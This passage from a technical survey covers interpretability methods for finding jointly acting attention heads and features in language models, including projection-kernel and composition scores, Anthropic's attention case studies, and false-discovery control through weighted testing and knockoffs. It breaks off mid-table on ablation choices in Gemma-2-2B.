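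### Comparing subspaces instead

To remove the influence of strength, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare only the directions that two heads use. A head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, and its query, key and value weights each read from another 64-dimensional subspace. To compare two subspaces, one finds the direction in each that makes the smallest angle with the other, then the closest pair of directions perpendicular to those, and so on. These are the principal angles, and the Projection Kernel (PK) is

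PK = Σ cos²θ_i

If two subspaces share k perpendicular directions and have nothing else in common, their PK is k. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces would have a PK of about 5.3. In the example with two dimensions, each later head has a PK of 1 with the earlier head, because the earlier head's subspace contains the later head's direction.

PK and the composition score mostly agree on ordinary pairs but disagree on the highest-scoring pairs, which are the ones a shortlist would include. Across all pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small, the two scores have a rank correlation between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on the route. Among pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19.

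#### Tests on the IOI circuit

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the 9,504 pairs and checked how many of the heads in the top pairs have a known role on the IOI task. They report precision averaged over all levels of recall:

| Score | Query route | Key route | Value route | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

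Since 36 of the 144 heads have such a role, a random ranking would score about 0.25. The composition score is barely better than that on average, and PK is clearly better on two of the three routes. On the value route, two standard measures of matrix similarity beat both, scoring 0.409 and 0.428. PK also has a higher average than the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

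However, this test counts individual heads, so a pair of IOI heads that never communicate improves the result as much as a pair with a known connection. The highest-ranked pairs give more direct evidence. Among the top 20 pairs for the query route, PK links an S-inhibition head to one of the name movers it steers and to two backup name movers. For the key route, it links previous-token heads to induction heads. In a two-layer model without MLPs, PK gave high scores to only two pairs, each joining a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and was noisier elsewhere.

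PK also misses some known connections. Duplicate-token and induction heads have small PK values with the key weights of S-inhibition heads, and these links are absent even from the top 30. Aghilar and colleagues found that these heads have some of the clearest joint effects in the circuit, so missing the links is a serious gap for a pair search. The signal may travel partly through other components, which a product of two heads' weights does not include.

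Ignoring strength also has a drawback, since a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its main one. A few hub heads take up much of the ranking. One of them, in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, attends mainly to its own token, and PK links it to many heads before and after it. In many newer models, several heads share key and value weights, which produces ties between candidates.

### A map of all the routes

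Wang keeps the composition score but changes the threshold for counting a score as a link. The method folds the fixed part of each normalisation step into the weights, then scores every route between components, including MLP neurons, the token embeddings and the final output weights. GPT-2 small has 633 million routes, and the calculation takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion routes, and the calculation takes 11 minutes.

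Randomly rotating one component's weights gives a baseline for C², which then averages exactly 1/d in a stream with d dimensions. In an untrained copy of GPT-2 small, the scores match this baseline. After training, 55% of the key routes between heads are more than two standard deviations above it and 34% are more than two below. Since 89% of the routes differ this much from the baseline, the comparison is little use for choosing a shortlist.

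Wang instead compares each pair of heads with others that use the same route and are the same number of layers apart. Each group's typical score is its median, and its spread is based on the median distance from that median, so a few extreme pairs don't distort either. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 1,051 of the 28,512 routes between heads in GPT-2 small qualify as links, connecting 717 of the 9,504 pairs. Testing those pairs by ablation would take 72 seconds at the speed assumed earlier, instead of 16 minutes for all of them. The selection shows only that the weights are unusually well aligned, and it gives no error rate for joint effects.

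The reduction in testing is much larger for neurons. Each pair's score is the absolute cosine between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads. Of the 623 million pairs in different layers of GPT-2 small, 78,861 score above 0.23, while chance would produce essentially none. Testing those pairs would take 2.2 hours, compared with 2.2 years for every pair of neurons. The 2,066 pairs above 0.5 have a median absolute correlation in activity of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so many of them are active together. Whether they act jointly is untested, and some could be interference weights.

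#### Communities of heads

Wang then groups the linked heads into communities using the Louvain method, which moves heads between groups and merges groups as long as this increases modularity. Modularity measures how far the links within groups exceed the number expected from each head's total number of links. In GPT-2 small, 133 heads fall into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. Repeating the procedure with ten random seeds gave similar groups, and the model's five strongest induction heads were always in the same group.

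Wang tested the community that contains these heads. Each test prompt consists of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The difference in loss between the two halves, called the induction gain, measures how much the model benefits from copying. The table shows the share of this gain that mean-ablating the community removed in each model. The controls are medians over five random sets of heads of the same size, either matched to the community layer by layer or drawn only from heads outside it.

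| Model | Heads in community | Community | Layer-matched heads | Outside heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The two smallest GPT-2 models gave the clearest results. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads did almost as much damage as ablating the community, and Wang treats this model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In GPT-2 large, ablating the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which means much of the damage was general.

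In Pythia-2.8B, the community holds 43% of all the heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers don't have enough other heads for a separate layer-matched control. Wang made up the shortfall with 222 heads from the community itself, which makes the 90.5% uninformative. The sets drawn only from outside the community give a cleaner comparison. Each contains about three quarters of the outside heads but destroys only 2.9% of the gain. These sets aren't matched by layer, though, so position in the network could explain part of the difference. The community's 443 heads also form 97,903 pairs, which is still a lot to search.

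Wang chose the community that contains the induction heads, which partly explains the contrast with random heads. But the other heads in the community matter too. In GPT-2 medium, ablating only the five induction heads removed 4.7% of the gain, while ablating only the other heads removed 75.4%.

#### Joint effects within a community

For GPT-2 small, the ablations of smaller groups are enough to calculate two joint effects:

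| Ablated heads | Gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Main previous-token head | 1.9% |
| Other 24 members | 13.5% |
| Previous-token head and other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

J between the previous-token head and the other 24 members is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = +57.5 percentage points. This is the OR pattern, so some of the 24 can presumably replace the previous-token head. J between the five induction heads and the remaining 25 members is 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9 = −39.0 points. This fits a chain in which the 25 supply information to the five. However, any two groups that each destroy more than half of the gain will have a negative J if their combined effect can't go much above 100%.

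Wang describes the whole community as redundant. The two values of J suggest that the redundancy lies mainly among the heads that supply the induction heads, but they don't identify the individual pairs responsible. Ablating the previous-token head and then scanning the 24 heads would take few runs and could find that head's partners.

The map's neuron scores passed a similar test. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they write to the five induction heads. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Ablating the top 100 removed only 0.6%. The high-scoring neurons therefore matter as a group, but most pairs of one such neuron and one induction head probably have very small joint effects.

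### Feature pairs in the attention score

Pairs of features need no such approximation, as long as the output measure is the attention score itself. Suppose the stream at the current token contains features i with activations u_i and directions d_i, and the stream at an earlier token contains features j. The score is then

score = Σ_i Σ_j s_ij, where s_ij = u_i u_j d_iᵀ W_QK d_j / √d_head

and d_head is the head's width. The stream also includes a constant and the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and these add terms of their own. Normalisation fits the same formula if its scale is fixed.

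Ablating feature i on the query side removes every term in row i, and ablating feature j on the key side removes every term in column j. Ablating both removes the row and the column, but the term they share disappears only once. So

J_ij = −s_ij

For example, suppose two features are active at the current token, with activations 2 and 1, and two at the earlier token, with activations 3 and 1. Their terms, leaving out the division by √d_head, are

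| | Key feature A (3) | Key feature B (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature 2 (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.0 |

The score is 3.4. It falls to 0.4 without feature 1, to 1.0 without feature A, and to 1.0 without both. The drops are 3.0, 2.4 and 2.4, so J = 2.4 − 3.0 − 2.4 = −3.0, which matches the prediction from the table of terms.

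With 16 active features at each of the two tokens, one run of the model gives all 256 terms.

#### What the softmax changes

The attention weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens as well. Suppose the head can attend to only one other token, a rival whose score doesn't depend on features 1 or A. The table gives the attention to the original token for two values of the rival's score:

| Ablated | Score | Attention, rival at 1 | Attention, rival at −3 |
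|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.4 | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| Feature 1 | 0.4 | 0.354 | 0.968 |
| Feature A | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| J | −3.0 | −0.56 | −0.03 |

The pair's share of the score is the same in both cases, but its joint effect on attention is 18 times as large when the rival is strong. A pair can therefore rank near the top by s_ij even though the head would attend to the same token without it.

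The softmax also creates joint effects that have no term in the sum. Suppose two query features each match a different key feature, each match adds 4 to the score, and the only competing position scores 0. The attention weight is 0.9997 with both matches, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither. The two query features then have J = +0.46 on the attention weight, which is the pattern of an OR. Their joint effect on the score is exactly zero, because both are on the query side and their contributions add. A list of query-key terms includes both matches but doesn't show that either can replace the other.

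### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used these sums to explain individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first found which heads carry the signal between two features on a prompt, calculating each head's contribution as the product of the two activations, the attention weight, and the strength of the connection through the head's value and output weights. They then listed the largest query-key terms for those heads.

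One prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from the keys of these heads only, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunts' names. With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the prompt, two separate matches contributed. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and features for names of aunts or uncles matched each other. The cross terms were weak. Under these conditions, the softmax can make one match a backup for the other.

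In the clearest example of two features acting jointly, a model is asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits the fruit, and another group does so when it doesn't. The term for "yellow" and "banana" in the attention score is positive in the first group and negative in the second, and the signs are reversed for "red" and "banana". Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently by matching the second number with a feature for numbers that are five apart.

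Other terms involve only one feature. For example, when the model answers a multiple-choice question, some heads attend to "correct answer" features partly because of a constant term in the query. This term is part of the key feature's individual effect, so it isn't a reason to shortlist a pair.

These interventions show that the features affect the answer, but none compares the separate effects of two features with their combined effect, so they don't measure J on the output. In the banana experiment, for instance, Kamath and colleagues changed the two colour features together and left the "banana" feature unchanged.

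#### What the method leaves out

The method lists scores for every token, but a researcher has to look for the competing tokens that matter. It also doesn't explain the role of position. Many models rotate queries and keys according to their tokens' positions, so a complete formula needs a different matrix for each distance between tokens.

Even if every term on a list of pairs of named features is exact, the list also misses pairs that involve the autoencoder's error, the part of the activations its features don't explain. Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the "correct answer" features arise, because this error obscured the inputs from other tokens.

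The terms also don't show how other heads compensate. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get the effect. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suggest that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

### Finding matched directions without a dictionary

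Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the errors of an autoencoder by working directly with queries and keys. The researcher chooses a property, such as the category "fruit", and collects two sets of query-key pairs. In one set the key matches the property that the query asks for, and in the other it doesn't, while everything else stays the same on average. Multiplying each query q by its key k gives a matrix qkᵀ, and the method compares the averages:

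ΔC = average of qkᵀ with a match − average of qkᵀ without a match

Anything the two sets have in common cancels out in ΔC. A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, with a strength for each pair. The number of strong pairs shows how many dimensions the property uses.

In a toy task with two known properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each as long as the head had enough dimensions to represent both. With too few, the head compressed the two properties into shared dimensions, and the method failed to separate them. Dimensions of one property then interacted with dimensions of the other, much like interference weights in the residual stream.

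Lee and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list, each of five categories corresponded to one direction. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in the five-dimensional space spanned by these directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one token to the other, so the heads must also use other information.

In a second test, the model had to identify which box contained a given object. The heads used the object's position in the list, which occupied two or three dimensions, and its identity, which occupied nine or ten. Swapping either kind of information moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Subtracting the two separate shifts from the combined shift would give the joint effect of the two mechanisms on attention. Splitting the attention score into a position part and an identity part also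 left a visible remainder. Because the two subspaces can overlap, the size of each part depends on which one the researcher removes first.

The method requires the researcher to name the property in advance and build matched prompts for it. It can therefore measure a suspected query-key pair well, but it can't search a dictionary for unknown pairs.

### Heads that work in parallel

A high composition score identifies a pair of heads in which one could feed the other, and a high query-key term identifies two features that could combine in a head's attention score. Both measures can miss heads that do the same job in parallel, because such heads may read the same information and write the same answer without either one reading the other's output.

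Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so they have no composition score. Two of the three name movers on the IOI task are such a pair, both in layer 9. The score also misses the interactions within a layer that Butler and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, if these aren't an artifact of their rescaling. Backup heads in later layers do have a score with the heads they replace, but it measures how well they read those heads' output, which a backup doesn't need to do.

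Communities can help where individual links don't, because two heads may be in the same community through shared partners. For example, GPT-2 small's main previous-token head has an OR pattern with other members of its community. But parallel heads can also end up in different communities, since the third name mover was never in the same community as the other two.

Similarity between weights of the same kind may be a better guide. Two heads that do the same job should have similar query weights, or similar output weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether PK could identify pairs of heads with the same role on the IOI task. Averaged over the four kinds of weights, PK ranked a pair with the same role above a pair with different roles 81% of the time, and the composition score did almost as well, at 79%. Both did poorly at the top of the ranking, however, with an average precision of 0.047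 for PK and 0.013 for the composition score. The test also counts name movers and backup name movers as different roles, so pairing a backup with the head it replaces counts as a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues found that OR-like connections almost always come from heads with the same function, which is some reason to expect similar heads to have a positive J. A researcher could check this by measuring J for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small and comparing how well similarity and composition scores rank the pairs with positive and negative J.

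## Spending the test budget and limiting false discoveries

The value of a structural prior depends on how many joint pairs its shortlist contains. Suppose about 1,400 components form 1,000,000 pairs, of which 200 are joint, and a prior gives a shortlist of 10,000 pairs that includes 120 of the joint ones. Recall is 120/200, or 60%, and the search misses the other 80 joint pairs. Joint pairs make up 1.2% of the shortlist but only 0.02% of all pairs, a 60-fold enrichment. With 1,000 prompts per pair and the speed assumed earlier, testing the shortlist takes 17 minutes and testing every pair takes 28 hours.

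Enrichment is recall divided by the share of pairs tested, so a short list can have high enrichment and low recall:

| Shortlist | Joint pairs in it | Recall | Enrichment | Tests per joint pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prior, 1,000 pairs | 40 | 20% | 200 | 25 |
| Good prior, 10,000 pairs | 120 | 60% | 60 | 83 |
| Good prior, 100,000 pairs | 160 | 80% | 8 | 625 |
| Weak prior, 10,000 pairs | 10 | 5% | 5 | 1,000 |
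| Random, 10,000 pairs | 2 | 1% | 1 | 5,000 |

Extending the good prior's shortlist from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs takes another 2.5 hours and finds 40 more joint pairs. That is 2,250 tests per joint pair found, still less than half of what random selection needs.

A prior can also do worse than random selection if it is based on the wrong relation, as composition scores would if most joint pairs were heads in the same layer. Overall recall can hide the fact that a prior misses one kind of pair entirely. If 200 joint pairs consist of 120 in which one member feeds the other and 80 in which one backs up the other, a prior that detects only feeding could reach 60% recall without finding any backups. A random sample contains very few joint pairs but is not biased toward either kind, so it helps estimate what a shortlist misses.

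Group ablation is harder for a prior to beat. For 1,400 components, ProxySPEX as Butler and colleagues ran it would take between about 30,000 and 120,000 runs per prompt. Testing a pair directly takes one run per prompt, so even the lower figure would cover a shortlist of 30,000 pairs, or 3% of the total. If group ablation recovered half of the joint pairs with those runs, a prior would need an enrichment above 17 to do better. A prior with an enrichment of 5 would find only 30 joint pairs. The recovery rate of one half is only an illustration, and heavy redundancy could make the actual rate much lower.

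### Limiting false discoveries

Ablation gives the same J every time on a fixed set of prompts, so a researcher needs statistics only to estimate the average J over all prompts of some kind. The researcher divides the average J in a sample by its standard error and converts the result into a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as far from zero if the true average is zero.

Accepting every pair with a p-value below 0.05 would be a mistake. Of the 9,880 shortlisted pairs without a joint effect, about 5%, or 494, would pass by chance and outnumber the true joint pairs four to one.

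The Bonferroni method divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With a million pairs, it accepts only p-values below 0.05/1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it also misses many pairs that do act jointly.

A researcher who plans to recheck the results can usually tolerate a few errors. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits it to a chosen level α. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

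p₍ₖ₎ ≤ αk/m

It then accepts the k pairs with the smallest p-values. The threshold becomes easier to meet as the number of discoveries grows, because a longer list can contain more errors before they exceed the allowed share.

Normalisation gives almost every pair in a transformer a tiny joint effect, so the researcher should test whether the size of the average J exceeds the smallest effect of interest, not whether J is zero.

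### Giving likely pairs an easier threshold

One way to use a prior is to test only the shortlisted pairs. Another is to test every pair but require less evidence for the likely ones. In *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006) give each test a positive weight, with the weights averaging 1. They divide each p-value by its weight and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the results. They prove that this still limits the false discovery rate to α.

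For example, take ten pairs and α = 0.1. The two pairs on the shortlist each have a weight of 3, and the other eight each have a weight of 0.5. The five pairs not shown have p-values above 0.3.

| Pair | p-value | Weight | p-value / weight | Accepted without weights | Accepted with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.012 | 0.5 | 0.024 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.050 | Yes | No |
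| D | 0.045 | 3 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| E | 0.200 | 3 | 0.067 | No | No |

The thresholds for the three smallest values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. With weighting, D now passes and C no longer does. A and B pass even though they were unlikely under the prior, whereas a hard cutoff would have excluded them from testing.

Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, give a formula for two-level weights. If a share ε of the pairs should have B times the weight of the rest, the weights are

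w₁ = B/(εB + 1 − ε) and w₀ = 1/(εB + 1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01 and B = 99, listed pairs have a weight of 50 and the rest about 0.505. In the Bonferroni version, this raises the threshold for listed pairs 50-fold, from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and lowers it by only about half for the others, to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The next table applies these rules to the million pairs and shows the expected number of joint pairs found with α = 0.05, for a prior with 60% recall and for one no better than random. It assumes that the tests are independent and that J averages five standard errors for each joint pair and zero for the rest.

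| Method | Pairs tested | Bonferroni, good prior | Bonferroni, random prior | Benjamini–Hochberg, good prior | Benjamini–Hochberg, random prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thresholds | 1,000,000 | 65 | 65 | 139 | 139 |
| Weights 9.2 and 0.92 | 1,000,000 | 84 | 64 | 158 | 138 |
| Weights 50 and 0.505 | 1,000,000 | 96 | 57 | 164 | 128 |
| Hard cutoff | 10,000 | 80 | 1 | 113 | 1 |

A random prior ruins the hard cutoff but does little harm to weighted testing, and the gentler weights lose almost no power. This agrees with Roeder and Wasserman, who found that bad guesses reduce power only slightly as long as a few pairs have large weights and the rest stay close to 1.

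The pairs with the largest predicted effects don't necessarily need the largest weights. For a one-sided test, Roeder and Wasserman show that the best weight for a pair whose true effect is ξ standard errors is

w(ξ) = (m/α) Φ̄(ξ/2 + c/ξ)

where Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and c is a constant that makes the weights average 1. The weight is largest when ξ = √(2c), where the pair has a 50% chance of passing. Much stronger pairs would pass anyway, and much weaker ones would probably fail even with help.

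#### The price of testing everything

Weighted testing saves no computation, because it needs a p-value for every pair. In the example, it takes 100 times as many tests as the cutoff does. With the same computation, a researcher could instead test the 10,000 listed pairs on 100,000 prompts each. This would reduce their standard errors to a tenth of their previous size, and virtually all 120 joint pairs on the list would pass, but the 80 joint pairs not on the list would remain undiscovered.

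Weighting the tests therefore makes most sense when results for every pair are available anyway, as is usual in genetics, where one dataset supplies all the tests. Random group ablation is similar because each run helps to estimate every pair's coefficient, so a prior could set the weights without extra runs. Nobody seems to have combined weighting with random group ablation on a language model.

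The proof for weighted Benjamini–Hochberg assumes independent p-values, but ablation tests aren't independent. They often use the same prompts, and two pairs that share a component also share some of their runs. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence, but for a million pairs its thresholds are about 14 times as strict.

Genovese and colleagues offer another method that works under any dependence. It starts with the pairs that pass weighted Bonferroni and adds a limited number of the next best pairs. If 96 pairs pass, the researcher can add 10 more and be 95% confident that at most 10% of the 106 are false. This is a stronger guarantee than controlling the false discovery rate, which limits only the average share of false pairs over many searches.

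### Separate data for the prior and the test

The guarantees for weighted testing require that, for a pair with no joint effect, the prior's score carry no information about the pair's p-value. Scores computed from the model's weights alone meet this condition if the researcher chooses the scoring rule before seeing the test results. Trying several rules and keeping the one that produces the most discoveries violates the condition.

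In the worst case, a researcher gives a weight of 50 to the 10,000 pairs with the smallest p-values in the test itself. If none of the million pairs acts jointly, an average of 2.5 pairs will fall below the weighted Bonferroni threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 92% instead of the intended 5%.

Reusing activations causes the same error less obviously. Suppose two features have J = −1 whenever they are active together, which happens on one prompt in 1,000. Their average J is −0.001, which is too weak for a researcher who wants only pairs with an average of at least 0.002 in magnitude. But a sample of 1,000 prompts has about an 8% chance of containing three or more prompts on which both features are active, which makes the measured average −0.003 or stronger. In those samples, a score based on how often the features are active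 together also rises to at least three times its usual value, so the pair gets extra weight when chance has exaggerated its joint effect.

The solution is to compute the score on one set of prompts and J on another. Text for language models is plentiful, so a second set is easy to get. A hard cutoff also requires separate prompts, because shortlisting a pair is a way of weighting it.

### Diamond: a control group for interactions

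P-values aren't always available. A score such as NID's ranks the pairs in one trained network but doesn't show how high a pair without an interaction could score by chance. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Diamond, a method that finds interactions between a model's inputs and estimates the false discovery rate without p-values. Nature Machine Intelligence published the method in September 2025, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*. Yang Lu, who led the work, says there that biologists can often test only about 10 interactions, so errors on a short list matter.

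Diamond uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the inputs. Swapping any input with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged, but once the real inputs are known, the knockoffs carry no further information about the outcome. They act as a control group. The method has five steps:

1. Create a knockoff for each of the p inputs.
2. Train a model on all 2p inputs, real and artificial.
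3. Score every pair with an existing interaction measure, such as one based on second derivatives.
4. Remove the part of each score that comes from the two inputs' individual importance.
5. Rank the pairs and use those with knockoffs to estimate how many of the top pairs are false.

The estimate in the last step is

(pairs with at least one knockoff − 2 × pairs with two knockoffs) / pairs with no knockoff

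where each count covers the pairs above the cutoff. If 50 real pairs pass, together with 14 that contain at least one knockoff, of which 2 contain two, the estimate is (14 − 4)/50 = 20%. The subtraction corrects for double counting. A false pair of two irrelevant inputs has three knockoff versions that could score equally well, because either or both inputs could be replaced, and the correction reduces these three to one.

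#### Why single effects have to come out first

Many interaction measures give high scores to two inputs that are each important, even if their effects only add. Knockoffs have no true individual effect, so the control pairs that contain them score much lower than the false pairs they should represent. The estimated error rate is therefore too low.

Chen and colleagues model each score as

e_ij = s_ij + g_i(e_i) + g_j(e_j) + b_ij + noise

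Here e_i and e_j measure the inputs' individual importance, g_i and g_j are smooth functions, and b_ij covers biases unrelated to the outcome. A regression fits every term except the interaction s_ij, and the remainder is the new score. This works only if most pairs don't interact, since otherwise the regression would absorb some of the interactions.

J already subtracts the single effects, so it doesn't need this correction. But J may be noisier for pairs with large single effects, so a control group for J would still have to match the real pairs in the size of their single effects.

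#### What the tests found

The main tests use the ten artificial functions on which Tsang and colleagues tested NID, with 20 irrelevant inputs added to the 10 relevant ones. With a target of 20%, Diamond controlled the false discovery rate for all the kinds of model tested, including neural networks and decision trees, but it failed without the fourth step. Three alternatives also failed. Two of them applied Benjamini–Hochberg or Benjamini–Yekutieli to permutation p-values, and neither correction is reliable when the p-values themselves are wrong.

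Chen and colleagues also report that Diamond still controlled the error rate with deliberately bad knockoffs, made by shuffling each input across the samples. This test provides little evidence about correlated inputs. They drew the inputs from a uniform distribution, apparently independently, and shuffling independent inputs already produces valid knockoffs.

On real data, Diamond did best with fruit-fly DNA, for which biologists have a partial list of known interactions between proteins that regulate genes. For most types of model, three to five of Diamond's top five interactions were on the list. The two methods based on permutation p-values had none in their top five. In a study of mortality among 14,407 Americans, earlier literature directly supported three of Diamond's top ten interactions.

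The paper explains many of the unsupported findings as indirect interactions, in which A interacts with B and B with C. Such chains are easy to find in biology, so the explanation is hard to refute. Diamond can't distinguish direct interactions from indirect ones. It also tends to overestimate its error rate, so it misses some true interactions.

### What would change for internal features

Diamond adds its knockoffs before training the model. A language model is already trained when its features are studied, and it cannot accept 16,384 extra features. A researcher could train a second model to predict the output from the real features and their knockoffs, but Diamond would find interactions in that second model. Those pairs would be candidates for ablation in the original network, but they would not be evidence of what it computes.

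Good knockoffs would also be harder to make. *Variable Selection with FDR Control for Noisy Data* explains that the standard method requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, although later work tolerates some error in estimating it. Sparse autoencoder features are zero on most tokens and have complicated correlations, so their distribution is hard to estimate.

Strong correlations make knockoffs less informative even when the distribution is known. Suppose two inputs follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ. If both knockoffs are equally different from their originals, the correlation between an input and its knockoff must be at least 2ρ − 1. With ρ = 0.99, this minimum is 0.98, so the knockoff is almost the same as the original and comparing them reveals little. Features in adjacent layers often carry the same signal, which makes such correlations likely.

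Direct ablation avoids most of these difficulties, because measuring J on many prompts gives an ordinary p-value. Knockoffs would be most useful for judging a ranking that is too long to test. A simpler control might be enough there, such as features with randomly rotated directions, similar to the baseline in Wang's map of attention heads. The control's scores would have to match those of real pairs that don't interact. A researcher could check this by ablating a sample of real pairs, selecting those with a negligible J and comparing their scores with the control's.

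### Precedents in genetics and experimental design

Geneticists have used known networks to guide a search for interactions. Qin, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Gene-gene interaction analysis incorporating network information via a structured Bayesian approach*, built a model that favours interactions within groups of related genes, assumes strong heredity and encourages connected genes to have similar effects. In simulations with 1,000 genes and 300 subjects, the task was to find 17 true interactions among 499,500 candidates. The table compares the model with glinternet, a regression method that assumes heredity but uses no network, and GEL, which uses the groups differently. In the harder case, only genes with weaker individual effects interacted.

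| Method | True, easier case | False, easier case | True, harder case | False, harder case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network model | 16.9 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| glinternet | 14.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| GEL | 12.7 | 104.6 | 11.8 | 99.0 |

In the harder case, recall was 79% with the network model and 44% with glinternet. But more than half of the network model's discoveries were false, so it would be better for drawing up a shortlist than for reporting final results. GEL made many errors even with the right network, so how a method uses the network also matters.

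The simulations gave the network model an advantage, because the true interactions followed the hierarchy it assumes. On real melanoma data, the genes and interactions it selected reappeared in 98% of random subsamples on average, compared with 7% to 78% for the six other methods. But it predicted no better than the best alternative, and none of its 34 interactions appeared in any other method's results. A strong prior can make results stable even when the prior is wrong, so stability alone doesn't show that the interactions are real.

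A researcher can also use early results to choose later experiments. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated experiments to choose which factors to set high or low in each new run. Their statistical model assumes that few factors matter and that interactions obey strong heredity. With 26 factors and only 16 runs, 30% of the factors the adaptive method reported as active were false positives, compared with 38% for the best fixed plan under the same model.

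The gain for interactions was smaller. With 6 factors and 14 runs, the adaptive method had an F1 score (which combines recall and precision) of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the fixed plan. This advantage disappeared by 24 runs, and there was no clear advantage with 4 or 8 factors. Adaptation helps after the early runs have identified the active factors but before there are enough runs to measure all their interactions anyway. The method's 95% intervals were also too narrow for active interactions, containing the true value only about 75% of the time.

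Both precedents assume strong heredity, so neither transfers directly to a search for backups. The interaction tests by Lejeune Herman and colleagues also covered at most 8 factors, or 28 pairs. A simpler adaptive search would test a few hundred pairs from each of several priors, then use most of the remaining budget on the priors that yielded the most joint pairs. The final p-values should come from prompts that were not used to make those choices.

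## How a reported pair is checked

A pair can pass a significance test without acting jointly, because of the kind of ablation used, because both components have large outputs, or because of how one dictionary divides up the activations. Each of these errors needs its own check, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least computing. The shortlist needs a separate check for joint pairs it left out, because testing the listed pairs can't find them.

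### New prompts and a second kind of ablation

Measuring a pair again on new prompts shows how much of a large J was due to chance. Suppose 9,880 pairs have no joint effect and each measurement of J has a standard error of 0.01. The largest J among them will typically be about 0.04 in magnitude. On an equal number of new prompts, that pair's J will usually be within 0.02 of zero. A real joint effect may shrink in the second measurement but won't disappear, so the second value is the one to report. The new prompts should also use different wording, in case the effect depends on one sentence template.

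The repeat should also use a different replacement value. An informal 2026 experiment on a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B shows how much the choice of value can matter. The feature responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The table shows how separately ablating each of four attention heads in that layer changed the feature's activation on artificial prompts that repeat a token.

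| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0 | +14% |

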